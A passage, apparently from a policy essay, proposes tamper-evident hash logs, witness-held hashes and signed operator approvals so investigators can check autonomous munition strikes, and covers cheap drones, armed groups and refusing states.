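In the minibus case, investigators find a part marked 1,234 in the wreckage and ask the witnesses for the matching hashes. The witnesses have a hash for every second of the flight, the last covering record 59,900. The army reveals the log with the radio frequencies hidden. The log shows the approval at record 59,400, half a second after the first image, and the army cannot substitute a version that gave the operator 10 seconds to decide. Only the last 100 records, from the final second of the dive, have no outside protection.

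The army's best remaining option would be to program the munition before launch to record a false approval ahead of every dive. Both chips would sign the entry, and the witnesses would accept the hashes. To prevent this, the operator's own device could sign each approval with a key that the army could not copy. If the log's first record contained a hash of the munition's software, an expert could also search that software for the code that writes false approvals.

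### Cheap drones, armed groups and states that refuse

Few armies would fit a second security chip to a hobby drone carrying a grenade. The pilot's ground equipment could instead hash the video and commands and send the hash over the internet. For a million 10-minute flights a year, the hashes would take up 32 megabytes, while the video, at 5 megabits a second, would take up 375 terabytes. An army could keep the video for a few months, or longer if anyone reported civilian harm. Hashing on the ground gives much weaker protection, since a pilot could unplug the recorder.

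Armed groups are harder to include because they cannot join most treaties. The pledges that dozens of them have signed with Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, are a partial precedent. These include promises not to use anti-personnel mines, and the Canton of Geneva keeps the signed documents. A group that wanted recognition might agree to lodge hashes in the same way. Most groups probably would not, and prosecutors would then have to rely on captured equipment, public videos and any data the drone's manufacturer held.

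Several powerful states are also likely to refuse, since they oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Arms exporters could put some pressure on their customers by making registration a condition of sale. They could also give the witnesses each munition's public key before delivery.

A state may also want the protection for itself, as the accusation against France at Gossi suggests. But a state could try to get that protection while registering only its most careful units. If the serial number of the munition that hit the minibus is missing from the register, investigators should ask who left it out and when.
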